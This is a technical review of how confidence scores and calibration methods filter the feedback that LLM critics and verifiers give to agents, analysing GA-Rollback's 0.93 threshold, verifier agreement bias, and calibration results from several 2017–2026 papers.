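Qi and colleagues trained a small classifier on the judge's written reasoning, which requires no access to the model's internals. Its inputs include the share of reasoning steps that agree with the final verdict and the share of quoted passages that appear in the source. With GPT-4.1-mini, the classifier reached AUCs of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91 on the benchmarks where the verdict probability had scored 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. On three of Indeed's factual checks with GPT-5.4-mini, flagging the 18–23% of verdicts with the lowest scores caught 71–88% of the errors.

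The method would need some changes for critics of agents. A critic that examines ten steps and finds one real fault should complain, even though it found no fault in the other nine. The share of steps agreeing with its verdict would then be low, even though the complaint is valid.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic trained on human decisions from a system in daily use. A seven-billion-parameter model proposed the next action in a customer-support program, such as sending a message or closing a chat, and a human operator accepted or corrected it. The critic learned from these decisions. It reads the session and the proposed action and writes either "accept" or "reject", and its score is the probability it assigns to "accept".

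| Score for proposed actions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action model's own confidence | 70.84% | 73.43% | 70.96% |
| Trained critic | 74.68% | 73.53% | 73.99% |

Precision is the share of approved actions that operators had accepted, and F1 combines precision and recall. Training raised precision by 3.84 percentage points and F1 by 3.03, with almost no change in recall. The gain is modest, given that the action model's own confidence needs no labelled decisions.

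The labels limit what this critic can learn. Borovkov and colleagues analysed 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37.2% had been acceptable. Some operators had rejected a suggestion only because they wanted a softer phrase or made an optional check first. The score is therefore the probability that an operator will accept an action, which is related to, but not the same as, the probability that the action is right. A score trained on whether users accept critiques would have the same problem.

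To train a score for usefulness, a builder would need to know whether each piece of feedback changed the outcome. That means running the agent from the same point with and without the feedback, probably several times because agents behave somewhat randomly. Collecting these labels takes far more computation than recording which suggestions were accepted.

### Cost, access and accuracy

The choice of confidence score may depend on access to token probabilities before it depends on accuracy. According to Qi and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models provided no token probabilities as of March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 provided them only when reasoning was turned off.

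| Score | Access needed | Extra cost | Event it comes closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability or entropy | Token probabilities, and for entropy the full distribution | Almost none | The critic would choose this wording |
| Verdict token | Token probabilities at one position | Almost none | The critic would give this verdict after this reasoning |
| P(True) | Token probabilities at one position | One short call | The event named in the question |
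| Stated number | Text only | A few tokens or one short call | The event named in the question |
| Agreement among samples | Text only, with random sampling | Several times as many calls | The critic would repeat itself |
| Trained classifier | Labels, and for a probe the model's activations | Training, then very little | The event recorded in the labels |

For P(True) and stated numbers, the last column describes what the builder asks the model to estimate, and the model's answer may be a poor estimate of it. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng and colleagues score an agent's actions before the agent takes them. They compared several of the scores in the table on four sets of tasks, and the AUCs below are for GPT-5.4.

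| Score | Recorded web tasks | Live web tasks | Phone apps | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Mean entropy | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Stated number | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Stated number after reasoning | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Experience bank | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Perplexity and entropy tended to rank wrong actions above correct ones on the web tasks, but they did reasonably well on phone apps. On the recorded web tasks, 19.4% of the proposed actions matched the reference, and using perplexity to drop the least confident half reduced that share to 12.4%. Perplexity still ranked these actions backwards when a more permissive model judge supplied the labels, so strict marking does not explain the result. An obvious click may be easy to predict whether or not it advances the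 task.

The experience bank gives the critic evidence from past runs. After each run, a model labels each action as productive or unproductive, and the system stores these labels with the confidence the critic had stated beforehand. Before rating a new action, the critic sees two similar productive actions and two similar unproductive ones. This method had the best AUC in every column, though 0.64 on command-line tasks is still weak. The confidence scores rate actions, not critiques, so the table mainly shows how much the ranking of methods can change between environments.

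### Confident false alarms and wrong remedies

Suppose a critic misreads an observation in the alarm-clock run and complains that the clock was on desk 1 all along. The complaint's wording is predictable, so its mean token probability is high. The verdict follows from the misreading, so the verdict token's probability is close to 1. The critic will probably also state high confidence, and it may repeat the same misreading each time it runs.

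Qi and colleagues' data show that this can be common. On the FEVER fact-checking benchmark, 95% of the wrong verdicts had a token probability above 0.999. For 59% of them, at least four-fifths of the reasoning steps also agreed with the verdict. Scores that only look for inconsistencies in the judge's own reasoning cannot detect such errors. Qi and colleagues conclude that no score computed after the judge has finished can detect them, but that is too strong. A program that searched the trajectory for the clock's location would expose this false alarm.

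A filter that uses an accurate verdict score would let the lamp critique through, because the critique's verdict is right. To catch the bad advice, the filter needs a separate score for the remedy, based on a question such as "Can the agent do this, and would it help?" The system can also check some remedies directly, for instance against the list of commands the game allows.

Even good advice may not help if the agent cannot carry it out. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) describes a web agent whose verifier correctly told it to calculate shipping costs before leaving a review. The agent responded with a series of poor actions and never recovered. A score based only on the critique would be the same for this agent as for a more capable one that could benefit from the advice.

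### Critics that approve the agent's mistakes

A critic may miss what the agent missed. In one of Andrade and colleagues' cases, the agent miscounted the objects in an image, and the verifier miscounted them too and approved the result.

The researchers found a general tendency to approve faulty work, which they call agreement bias. They tested 14 verifier configurations on about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The verifiers were multimodal models, which read both images and text, and they rated each run a success, a partial success or a failure based on its screenshots and actions. The researchers took the correct verdicts from the benchmarks' own scripts, after repairing faults in the VisualWebArena scripts.

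| Verifier | Failed runs caught | Successful runs approved | Failed runs caught, two-step method | Successful runs approved, two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 96% | 51% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 96% | 65% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 86% | 87% | 85% |

The bias appeared even when the verifier and the agent came from different model families, so using a different critic model is not enough to remove it. Weaker verifiers had more trouble with stronger agents. Gemini 2.0 caught only 28% of the failures in web runs by an agent based on Gemini 2.5. These verifiers date from 2025, and the stronger ones in the study caught many more failures, so current models may do better.

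The confidence scores did little to help identify the wrong approvals. When Andrade and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10, 74% of the ratings fell in the top tenth of the scale, although only 47% of the web runs had succeeded. They tried to correct this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert scores into probabilities. The share of failures caught rose only from 37% to 40%, because runs with the same rating still get the same probability.

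Taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not help either. On the web tasks, it raised the share of failures caught only from 47% to 48%. A single sampled verdict on a failed web run was right only 48% of the time, so the majority was often wrong too.

The votes contained some information that the majority rule discards. If a verifier usually approves everything, three "failure" verdicts out of eight can be a warning sign. When the researchers applied Platt scaling to the share of eight samples that approved each run and tuned the cut-off, the verifier caught 68% of failures instead of 41%, but approved 77% of successful runs instead of 92%. The scaling and tuning required hundreds of correctly labelled runs from the same benchmark, and with less carefully chosen cut-offs the verifier caught only 56–57% of failures.

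Their own remedy needs no labels and takes two steps. The verifier first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how someone would normally complete such a task. It then judges the full run using that description. The agent's choices cannot influence the description because the verifier writes it before seeing the run.

In one example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain type put an item in the cart without comparing prices or checking out. Ordinary verifiers approved the run and generated reasons to justify it. The two-step verifier flagged that the agent had not compared prices.

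The two-step method increased the share of failures caught by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14 points across the models tested. It also helped agents when the verifier gave them feedback during the task. On VisualWebArena, the agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with an ordinary verifier and 54% with the two-step verifier. On OSWorld, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. The two-step version used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone on the web tasks, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary verifier.

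The web results also give an estimate of how reliable the complaints were. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ordinary verifier caught 47% of failed runs and wrongly rejected 10% of successful ones. Since 53% of the runs had failed, about 84% of its complaints were right. The two-step verifier caught 71% of failures and wrongly rejected 16% of successes, for a precision of about 83%. It raised recall by 24 points with almost no loss of precision. A filter on the ordinary verifier's complaints could at best have removed the 16% that were false alarms, and would not have caught the 53% of failed runs that the verifier had approved.

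## A fixed threshold tested: the GA-Rollback experiments

In March 2025, Li and colleagues released their work on GA-Rollback, a system in which they call the agent the generator and the critic the assistant. In their main experiments, one model plays both roles under different prompts. They tested a fixed confidence threshold directly by running the same agent and critic with and without the filter.

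### From a complaint to a second attempt

After each action, the critic reviews the trajectory step by step, starting from the latest action when the trajectory is long. It is prompted to locate the first error, explain it and say how to correct it. The filter drops any complaint whose mean token probability is below 0.93, and every other complaint triggers a rollback.

In the alarm-clock run, the critic complained after action 7 and placed the error at action 4, so the system had to undo 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 actions. After the system replayed actions 1 to 3, the agent used the critique to choose a new action 4, and this time it took the clock. In the earlier notation, it chose from $s_4 \oplus f$ instead of $s_8 \oplus f$. The system caps the number of actions it undoes because a long jump back can lose useful details.

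Rollback removes the failed actions from the trajectory, but the system adds a record of past mistakes to the prompt so that the agent does not repeat them. GA-Rollback allows at most six rollbacks per task.

Rollback makes false alarms more harmful. In a system that only adds text, the agent can ignore a bad critique and keep its work, but in GA-Rollback, a false alarm that passes the filter erases sound actions and uses up one of the six rollbacks. The method also needs a resettable environment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some real environments do not allow resets and recommend extra checks before any irreversible action.

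On household tasks, a second rule delays the critic's first review until the agent has taken six actions, because the critic might mistake early exploration for error. If a rollback leaves fewer than six actions in the trajectory, reviews pause until the agent is back to six. After the rollback in the alarm-clock run, for example, the agent had to take three more actions before the next review. When Li and colleagues varied the wait on ALFWorld, success rose by 4 to 8 percentage points as the wait grew to about six actions, then declined. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of diagnosing a long trajectory full of errors.

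### Choosing 0.93

Li and colleagues set the threshold by trial. They ran two open-weight models, GLM4-9B-Chat and Qwen2.5-14B, on ALFWorld and on WebShop, the simulated shop from the bedspread example. For each model and benchmark, they plotted the critic's confidence scores, then tested thresholds across the range of scores in steps of 0.01, measuring the agent's success rate at each.

Success was relatively low without a filter and highest at thresholds around 0.93 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.93 kept most of the critiques, while 0.98 kept only those with the highest scores. The GA-Rollback paper gives two reasons for choosing 0.93: it was close to the best setting for both models, and at 0.98 the system would generate many critiques only to discard them.

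The two regions are a little puzzling. If a higher score reliably meant a better complaint, raising the threshold should help while it removes mostly false alarms and hurt once it removes mostly correct complaints, producing a single peak. The second peak may be noise, or the best threshold may differ between tasks.

The threshold also appears to have been tuned on the evaluation benchmarks. Li and colleagues describe no separate validation tasks for the sweep, and both benchmarks used in the sweep reappear in the main results. Picking the best of several settings on the test tasks tends to exaggerate the benefit. If the threshold made no difference and success rates varied by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten settings would still score about 2.3 points above the average. Using one threshold for all four combinations reduces this bias, since a lucky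 result in one does not carry over to the others.

Li and colleagues also used the 0.93 threshold on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the agent combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The sweep did not include this benchmark, so it offers a partial check on whether tuning inflated the filter's gains on the other two. The gain on Game of 24 was the smallest of the three, which is consistent with inflation, but the gains differ too little to settle the question.

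### What the filter added

The main evidence for the filter is an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system at a time. Li and colleagues ran it with Qwen2.5-14B as both agent and critic. They sampled 500 tasks each from Game of 24 and WebShop. Their ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 tasks. The table converts their success rates to numbers of tasks solved.

| | Game of 24 (of 500) | ALFWorld (of 134) | WebShop (of 500) |
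|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 27 (5.4%) | 105 (78.3%) | 170 (34.0%) |
| Critic without filter | 77 (15.4%) | 111 (82.8%) | 186 (37.2%) |
| Critic with filter | 86 (17.2%) | 118 (88.1%) | 206 (41.2%) |
| Gain from the filter | 9 | 7 | 20 |

Even without the filter, the critic's complaints had a positive average effect on all three benchmarks. The filter accounted for 20 of the 36 extra tasks solved on WebShop and 7 of the 13 on ALFWorld, but only 9 of the 59 on Game of 24.

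Each of these gains could be due to chance. If the runs with and without the filter were independent samples, the 95% margins of error on the differences would be about 5 points for Game of 24, 8 for ALFWorld and 6 for WebShop, all larger than the gains. The runs probably used the same tasks, which would make the comparison more precise. The added precision depends on how many tasks succeeded only with the filter and how many only without it, but Li and colleagues report only the totals. Scores improved on all three benchmarks, which is some evidence that the filter helps.

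Repeated results also indicate how noisy the scores are. For what seems to be the same set-up, Li and colleagues report 89.6% on ALFWorld in their main results and 88.1% in the ablation, a difference of two tasks. On Game of 24, they report 17.2% in one comparison and 18.4% in another. If both used 500 puzzles, the difference is six solved puzzles, compared with the nine credited to the filter.

Even if the gains are real, they might not come from the confidence score. The filter also reduces the number of interventions, and fewer interventions may be better for the agent regardless of which ones remain. The early-silence rule blocks complaints without considering confidence, and removing it lowered ALFWorld success from 118 tasks to 108, a bigger loss than removing the filter caused. This suggests that the number of interventions matters. Li and colleagues did not compare the filter with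 one that discards the same share of complaints at random, which would be a fair test of the score.

They did vary the size of the critic while keeping the 14-billion-parameter agent.

| Critic | Game of 24 | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 78.3% | 34.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 6.8% | 82.8% | 38.4% |
| 3 billion | 9.4% | 85.8% | 39.2% |
| 7 billion | 10.2% | 86.6% | 39.6% |
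| 14 billion | 17.2% | 88.1% | 41.2% |
| 72 billion | 19.4% | 90.3% | 44.0% |

Larger critics did better throughout. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter critic with one five times the size helped the agent complete 11, 3 and 14 more tasks on the three benchmarks. The filter produced roughly the same gains with almost no extra computation.

More surprisingly, the smallest critic with the filter matched the unfiltered 14-billion-parameter critic on ALFWorld and slightly beat it on WebShop. A model that small is unlikely to be good at diagnosing another model's mistakes, so some of the benefit may come from the rollback itself, which gives the agent another attempt whether or not the critique is sound. Rolling back at random points would show how much, but the experiments include no such control.

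The quality of the critique clearly mattered on Game of 24, where the agent solved only seven more puzzles with the smallest critic's help. In one example, the agent had to use 1, 2, 10 and 13, and it started with 13 − 10 = 3. The critic flagged this step and supplied a complete solution, (13 − 1) + 2 + 10. Part of the large gain on this benchmark probably comes from the critic solving the puzzle for the agent.

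### Which complaints did the filter remove?

Li and colleagues describe the complaints below 0.93 as low-confidence noise, but they do not report how many of those complaints were right, or the critic's precision or recall before and after filtering. The success rates are consistent with a filter that removes mostly false alarms, but also with one that removes the same share of right and wrong complaints and helps by interrupting the agent less often.

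In Game of 24, a short program could check every complaint to show whether the ones below 0.93 were wrong more often. After any step, it can try every combination of the remaining numbers to determine whether 24 is still possible. In the example above, the remaining 1, 2 and 3 can make at most 9, so the critic was right to fault the first step.

The distribution of the critic's confidence scores doesn't show whether the critic is overconfident. Li and colleagues found that the distribution was roughly bell-shaped, and took this as a sign that the critic was neither extremely overconfident nor extremely underconfident. But overconfidence means that the scores are higher than the critic's accuracy, so detecting it requires knowing how often the critic is right. For example, a bell centered on 0.95 would look the same whether 95% or 50% of the critic's complaints were right. In the first case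 the average score would match the critic's accuracy, and in the second the critic would be overconfident by 45 percentage points.

Most of the scores were above 0.93. The score reflects only how predictable the critic's wording was, both in its review of earlier steps and in the complaint itself, so a threshold of 0.93 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy. If the scores were probabilities of being right, more than nine in ten of the complaints scoring above 0.93 would be correct, leaving little for a filter to remove.

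That makes it doubtful that 0.93 would suit another critic. If a model writes more predictably, all its complaints might score above 0.93 and the filter would block nothing. If its wording is more varied, the filter might block nearly all of them. Even a new prompt could shift the scores. Li and colleagues list the fixed threshold and the fixed number of silent steps among their limitations, because both have to be found by experiment, and suggest adjusting them during a run instead.

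### Cost, and results with other agents

GA-Rollback uses far more tokens and time than the agent alone because the critic rereads the trajectory after nearly every action. On WebShop with Qwen2.5-14B, it used 34,100 tokens per task instead of 5,400 and took 116 seconds instead of 22. It completed 36 more of the 500 tasks, which amounts to about 400,000 additional tokens per extra success. The filter does little to reduce this overhead, since the system scores the critic's feedback only after the critic has written it.

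Reflexion, which lets an agent that has failed write notes on what went wrong and start again, did almost as well as GA-Rollback with fewer tokens. With two attempts per task, it succeeded on 39.6% of WebShop tasks using 7,200 tokens, compared with 41.2% for GA-Rollback. However, it requires a signal that the first attempt failed. Combining the two methods gave the highest success rate, 45.2%, and used 49,700 tokens per task.

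The benefit was much smaller with GPT-4o, the only proprietary model that Li and colleagues tested. It completed 62 of 200 WebShop tasks alone and 64 with GA-Rollback. However, its average reward, which gives credit for partly suitable purchases, fell from 51.0 to 47.4.

Li and colleagues also tested GA-Rollback on agents that wrote out their reasoning between actions, in the ReAct style. Across five open-weight models on ALFWorld and WebShop, adding GA-Rollback lowered success in seven of the ten cases. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, fell from 89.6% to 83.6% on ALFWorld, a loss of eight tasks. The bedspread run used this combination, so the filter let a disputed complaint through in at least one case.

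Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, reran GA-Rollback with newer models as a baseline for their own recovery method. They ran the tests on ALFWorld; ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments; and GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and other tools. Their comparison agent used ReAct.

| Model | Average success, ReAct alone | Average success, GA-Rollback | ALFWorld, ReAct alone | ALFWorld, GA-Rollback | Rollbacks per 100 ALFWorld tasks |
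|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 41.0% | 67.2% | 77.6% | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 47.7% | 85.8% | 62.7% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 70.0% | 96.3% | 89.6% | 4.9 |

GA-Rollback helped the weakest model and hurt the other two. The rollback counts do not support the explanation that stronger agents suffer more from a critic's false alarms. Per 100 ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek-V3 solved 23.1 fewer with GA-Rollback, which made 22.4 rollbacks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 6.7 fewer, with 4.9 rollbacks. Even if every rollback had ruined a different task, something else must have contributed to the losses, perhaps a difference in how the researchers implemented the agent. Yu and colleagues list the six-action wait in their settings but not a confidence threshold, so they may have run GA-Rollback without its filter. Their results show that GA-Rollback's gains do not carry over reliably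 to new set-ups, but are weak evidence about the filter.

### Uncertainty as a guide to where to roll back

A rollback system can also use uncertainty to decide how far back to go. In August 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues tested this for code generation in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*. Their system writes a program about one line at a time. After each line, it checks the syntax, runs the available tests and looks for repetition. A failed check triggers a rollback, usually to the line where the error appeared.

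That line may not be the source of the problem, since a program can crash well after the mistake that caused the crash. If the system fails more than twice in a row at the same place, or has no usable error location, it goes back to the statement where the model was most uncertain. It calculates uncertainty from the probabilities of the code's own tokens and picks the highest value, with no threshold. The system therefore uses a program's checks to detect errors, and uncertainty only to help choose where to restart. GA-Rollback uses a model's judgment for both, and discards that judgment if confidence is too low.

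The signals helped, though less than the rollback did. Wu and colleagues compared versions of the system using CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

| Version | Problems solved | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 23% | 42% |
| Rollback guided by checks | 33% | 53% |
| Rollback guided by checks and uncertainty | 39% | 61% |

The last two versions differ only in the use of uncertainty, which added about ten solved problems. This result comes from one run with one model, and Wu and colleagues report no significance tests. In a separate comparison with the same token limit for each method, rollback to the reported error line solved 53 problems and the version with uncertainty solved 68. On 90 harder competition problems, the counts were only two and four.

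The same comparison suggests why uncertainty helped. On HumanEval, the version without it averaged 72 rollbacks per problem, compared with 13 for the version with it. Without uncertainty, the system apparently kept returning to the same line and failing again. Any rule that sent it further back might have broken the loop, even a random choice of line, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

The experiments tested eight measures of uncertainty. CodeLlama-7B solved between 36% and 44% of HumanEval problems, depending on the measure, compared with 33% without any of them. No measure was best across all models and benchmarks, and the two that required five extra passes through the model had no consistent advantage over those that needed less computation. These results also fit the idea that moving to a different line mattered more than exactly how the system chose it.

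Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that the chosen lines were sensible. On HumanEval, the next check succeeded after 78% of the rollbacks chosen by uncertainty. The researchers could compare the chosen line with a reported error in only 226 of 1,346 rollbacks. In 86% of those, the chosen line was within three lines of the error, but most lines in a short function are close to the error anyway.

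Uncertainty also varied with the type of mistake. It averaged 1.85 at syntax errors, 0.94 where the code used an undefined name, and 0.70 where it passed an unsuitable value to a function. Uncertainty was lowest for code that was well formed but wrong, much as a critic can be confident in a false alarm.

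## Calibration: making a confidence score match how often the critic is right

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the critic is right, so that 80% of the complaints scored 0.8 are correct. GA-Rollback's threshold of 0.93 does not correspond to any known rate of correct complaints. With enough labelled examples, a builder can measure how far the scores are from the actual rates and adjust the scores to match.

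### Measuring calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for classifiers. The same definition works for feedback. Let $Y = 1$ if a piece of feedback $f$ is right and $Y = 0$ if it is wrong. The score $c$ is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid c(f) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0, 1]$$

Few complaints share exactly the same score, so in practice the builder sorts them into bins of similar scores. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its feedback that was right on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

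$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,r_m - \bar{c}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of items in bin $m$, $r_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $\bar{c}_m$ is their average score. The table shows this calculation for an invented critic with 100 complaints.

| Scores | Complaints | Average score | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
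| 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 0.65 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30 | 0.85 | 70% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| All | 100 | 0.85 | 69% | | ECE = 0.160 |

A builder who reads these scores as probabilities and sets a threshold of 0.9 would expect 38 of the 40 complaints that reach the agent to be right, but only 32 are.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, and *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) cites a proof that binning underestimates the true error. Opposite errors within a bin cancel out. Suppose 50 complaints score 0.6 and are right 80% of the time, while another 50 score 0.9 and are right 70% of the time. If the two groups are in separate bins, the ECE is 0.20. If they are in the same bin, the average score and the fraction of correct complaints are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero.

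Small samples, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If a perfectly calibrated critic's complaints all scored about 0.8, the share of correct complaints in a sample of ten would differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, just by chance. An ECE of 0.1 computed from ten complaints per bin is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

### Calibration and ranking are different properties

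A score can be well calibrated and still be useless for filtering. Good calibration also isn't necessary for perfect filtering. Suppose 80% of a critic's complaints are right, and it scores every right one 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97. The score's ECE with ten equal bins is about 0.19, but its AUC is 1 because a threshold of 0.98 separates the right complaints from the wrong ones perfectly.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured both properties for judges that choose the better of two texts, counting a verdict as right if it matched the majority of human annotators. These are their results for GPT-4-turbo on chatbot answers (AlpacaEval) and summaries (TL;DR).

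| Confidence score | AlpacaEval, ECE | AlpacaEval, AUC | TL;DR, ECE | TL;DR, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

The top two scores are almost equally miscalibrated, but on summaries the verdict probability ranks verdicts far better than the other score. Comparing them by ECE alone would miss this difference.

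In Jung and colleagues' own method, simulated annotators, the judge answers five times, each time after seeing five examples of one human annotator's preferences, and the system averages the probabilities. Much of the improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people. When the researchers replaced the preferences in the examples with random ones, the ECE on AlpacaEval was still only 0.113, and the AUC was 0.705.

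For scores to be calibrated, their reliability curve must lie on the diagonal, not just rise. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a verifier estimate how much of a desktop task an agent had completed, and plotted these estimates against human ratings. The curve rose throughout, so higher scores did go with more complete work, but that alone doesn't show that the scores were calibrated.

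### Four ways to rescale a score

The usual methods leave the critic unchanged and fit a function that converts its raw scores into better-calibrated ones. They all need labelled examples, which for a filter are pieces of feedback marked right or wrong, ideally from tasks the critic was not trained on.

Two of the methods work on the logit $z$, the log-odds $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. When a critic chooses between "correct" and "incorrect", $z$ is the difference between the model's raw values for the two words. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts $z$ back into a probability.

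| Method | What it fits | Effect on the order of feedback | Typical failure with few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number $T$ in $\sigma(z/T)$ | None | If every labelled complaint is right, $T$ goes to zero and all complaints score 1 |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers in $\sigma(az+b)$ | None if $a$ is positive, a full reversal if negative | A few odd examples can change the slope or even its sign |
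| Isotonic regression | A step function that never falls | Creates ties | Steps at 0 or 1 that rest on a handful of examples |
| Histogram binning | The share right in each of several fixed bins | Creates ties and can swap bins | Each bin's value is mostly noise |

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling fit their parameters to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Isotonic regression and binning minimise the squared difference between the new scores and the labels.

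Temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, because dividing the logit $z$ by a positive number never changes its sign. If a critic complains whenever it thinks an error is more likely than not, but only 40% of its complaints are right, no temperature can lower the scores to 0.4. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant $b$ to every logit. Builders will often need that shift, since false alarms can easily outnumber correct complaints when most of an agent's steps are sound.

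Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling. It fits a function that never falls as the score rises. Suppose five complaints score 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and the labels in that order are wrong, right, wrong, right, right. The method starts with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Because the second value is higher than the third, it replaces both with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Any later complaint that scores 0.95 or more will now count as certain, based on only two examples. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes the same trade-off, saying that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order but overfits more easily than Platt scaling.

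The best evidence for simple methods comes from image classifiers. Guo and colleagues compared calibration methods on 19 combinations of model and dataset. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, they fitted each method on 5,000 labelled images. The network's ECE was 16.5% before correction, 5.0% after isotonic regression, 2.7% after binning and 1.3% after temperature scaling. A generalisation of Platt scaling with about 10,000 parameters raised it to 25.5%. On text classification, temperature scaling had no clear advantage. A builder with a few hundred labelled critiques has much less data than that, which strengthens the case for fitting only one or two parameters.

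### What happens to a threshold

Suppose a critic's logit for "incorrect" is 3 higher than its logit for "correct". The critic then gives its complaint a probability of $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reduces the gap to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82. The table shows the effect of the same temperature on four complaints and on a threshold of 0.93.

| | Logit gap | Score before | Score at temperature 2 |
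|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint A | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Complaint B | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| *Threshold* | *2.59* | *0.93* | *0.78* |
| Complaint C | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Complaint D | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The filter delivers A and B in both cases. Temperature scaling changed every score but not the order, so each threshold on the new scale has an exact equivalent on the old one. But a builder who keeps the threshold at 0.93 after scaling will block all four complaints. Scaling fitted to one task can suppress useful interventions on another in the same way.

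Temperature scaling is sure to preserve the order of critiques only when applied to the final score. GA-Rollback averages the probabilities of many tokens, and scaling each token before averaging can reorder critiques. For example, suppose there are two candidate tokens at each position, and one critique has token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30 while another has 0.65 and 0.65. Their averages are 0.645 and 0.65, so the second critique ranks higher. At a temperature of 2, the averages become 0.65 and 0.58, so the first ranks higher.

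Rescaling a single score therefore adds no new filters. If Li and colleagues had calibrated their scores before trying thresholds, they would have had the same filters to choose from, only at different threshold values. Calibration instead helps the builder choose a threshold, because a calibrated score of 0.8 means the complaint has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The builder can weigh that chance against the harm from false alarms and lost corrections without testing every setting on the agent.

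Calibration also makes scores from different critics comparable. Suppose one critic's complaints score about 0.95 and are right 70% of the time, while another's score about 0.80 and are right 90% of the time. A shared threshold of 0.9 on the raw scores would deliver only the less reliable critic's complaints. If the builder fits a separate curve for each critic, the scores become 0.70 and 0.90, and a shared threshold can select the more reliable complaints. Calibration improves the filter here because separate curves change the ranking of the combined complaints. Fitting separate curves for different kinds of complaint can help in the same way, though each curve needs its own labels.

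### Evidence from verifiers of coding agents

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, December 2025) describes verifiers that read a coding agent's trajectory and estimate the probability that it fixed the bug. Two early versions were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising success by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but one had three times the calibration error of the other. When the scores were used as rewards to train an agent, the agent improved steadily with the better-calibrated verifier, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

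Picking the best attempt only requires ranking the attempts correctly, whereas rewards and fixed thresholds depend on the size of the scores. The result therefore suggests that a critic can do well in a selection test and still be unsuitable for a filter with a preset threshold. However, it does not isolate the effect of calibration, because the two verifiers' AUCs also differed by 0.095.

Another of their experiments separates the two properties better. They trained verifiers on equal amounts of data but varied the proportion of successful to failed runs, then tested them on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max.

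| Successes to failures in training | AUC | ECE | Success when picking the best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Ranking and selection hardly changed, but calibration error more than quadrupled, probably because a verifier trained mostly on failures underestimates the chance of success, and this agent succeeded 67% of the time. Critics of individual steps will overestimate the chance of an error if their training data contain far more faults than an agent normally makes. Platt scaling could correct much of this bias with a constant shift, provided the labelled examples contain a realistic share of faults.

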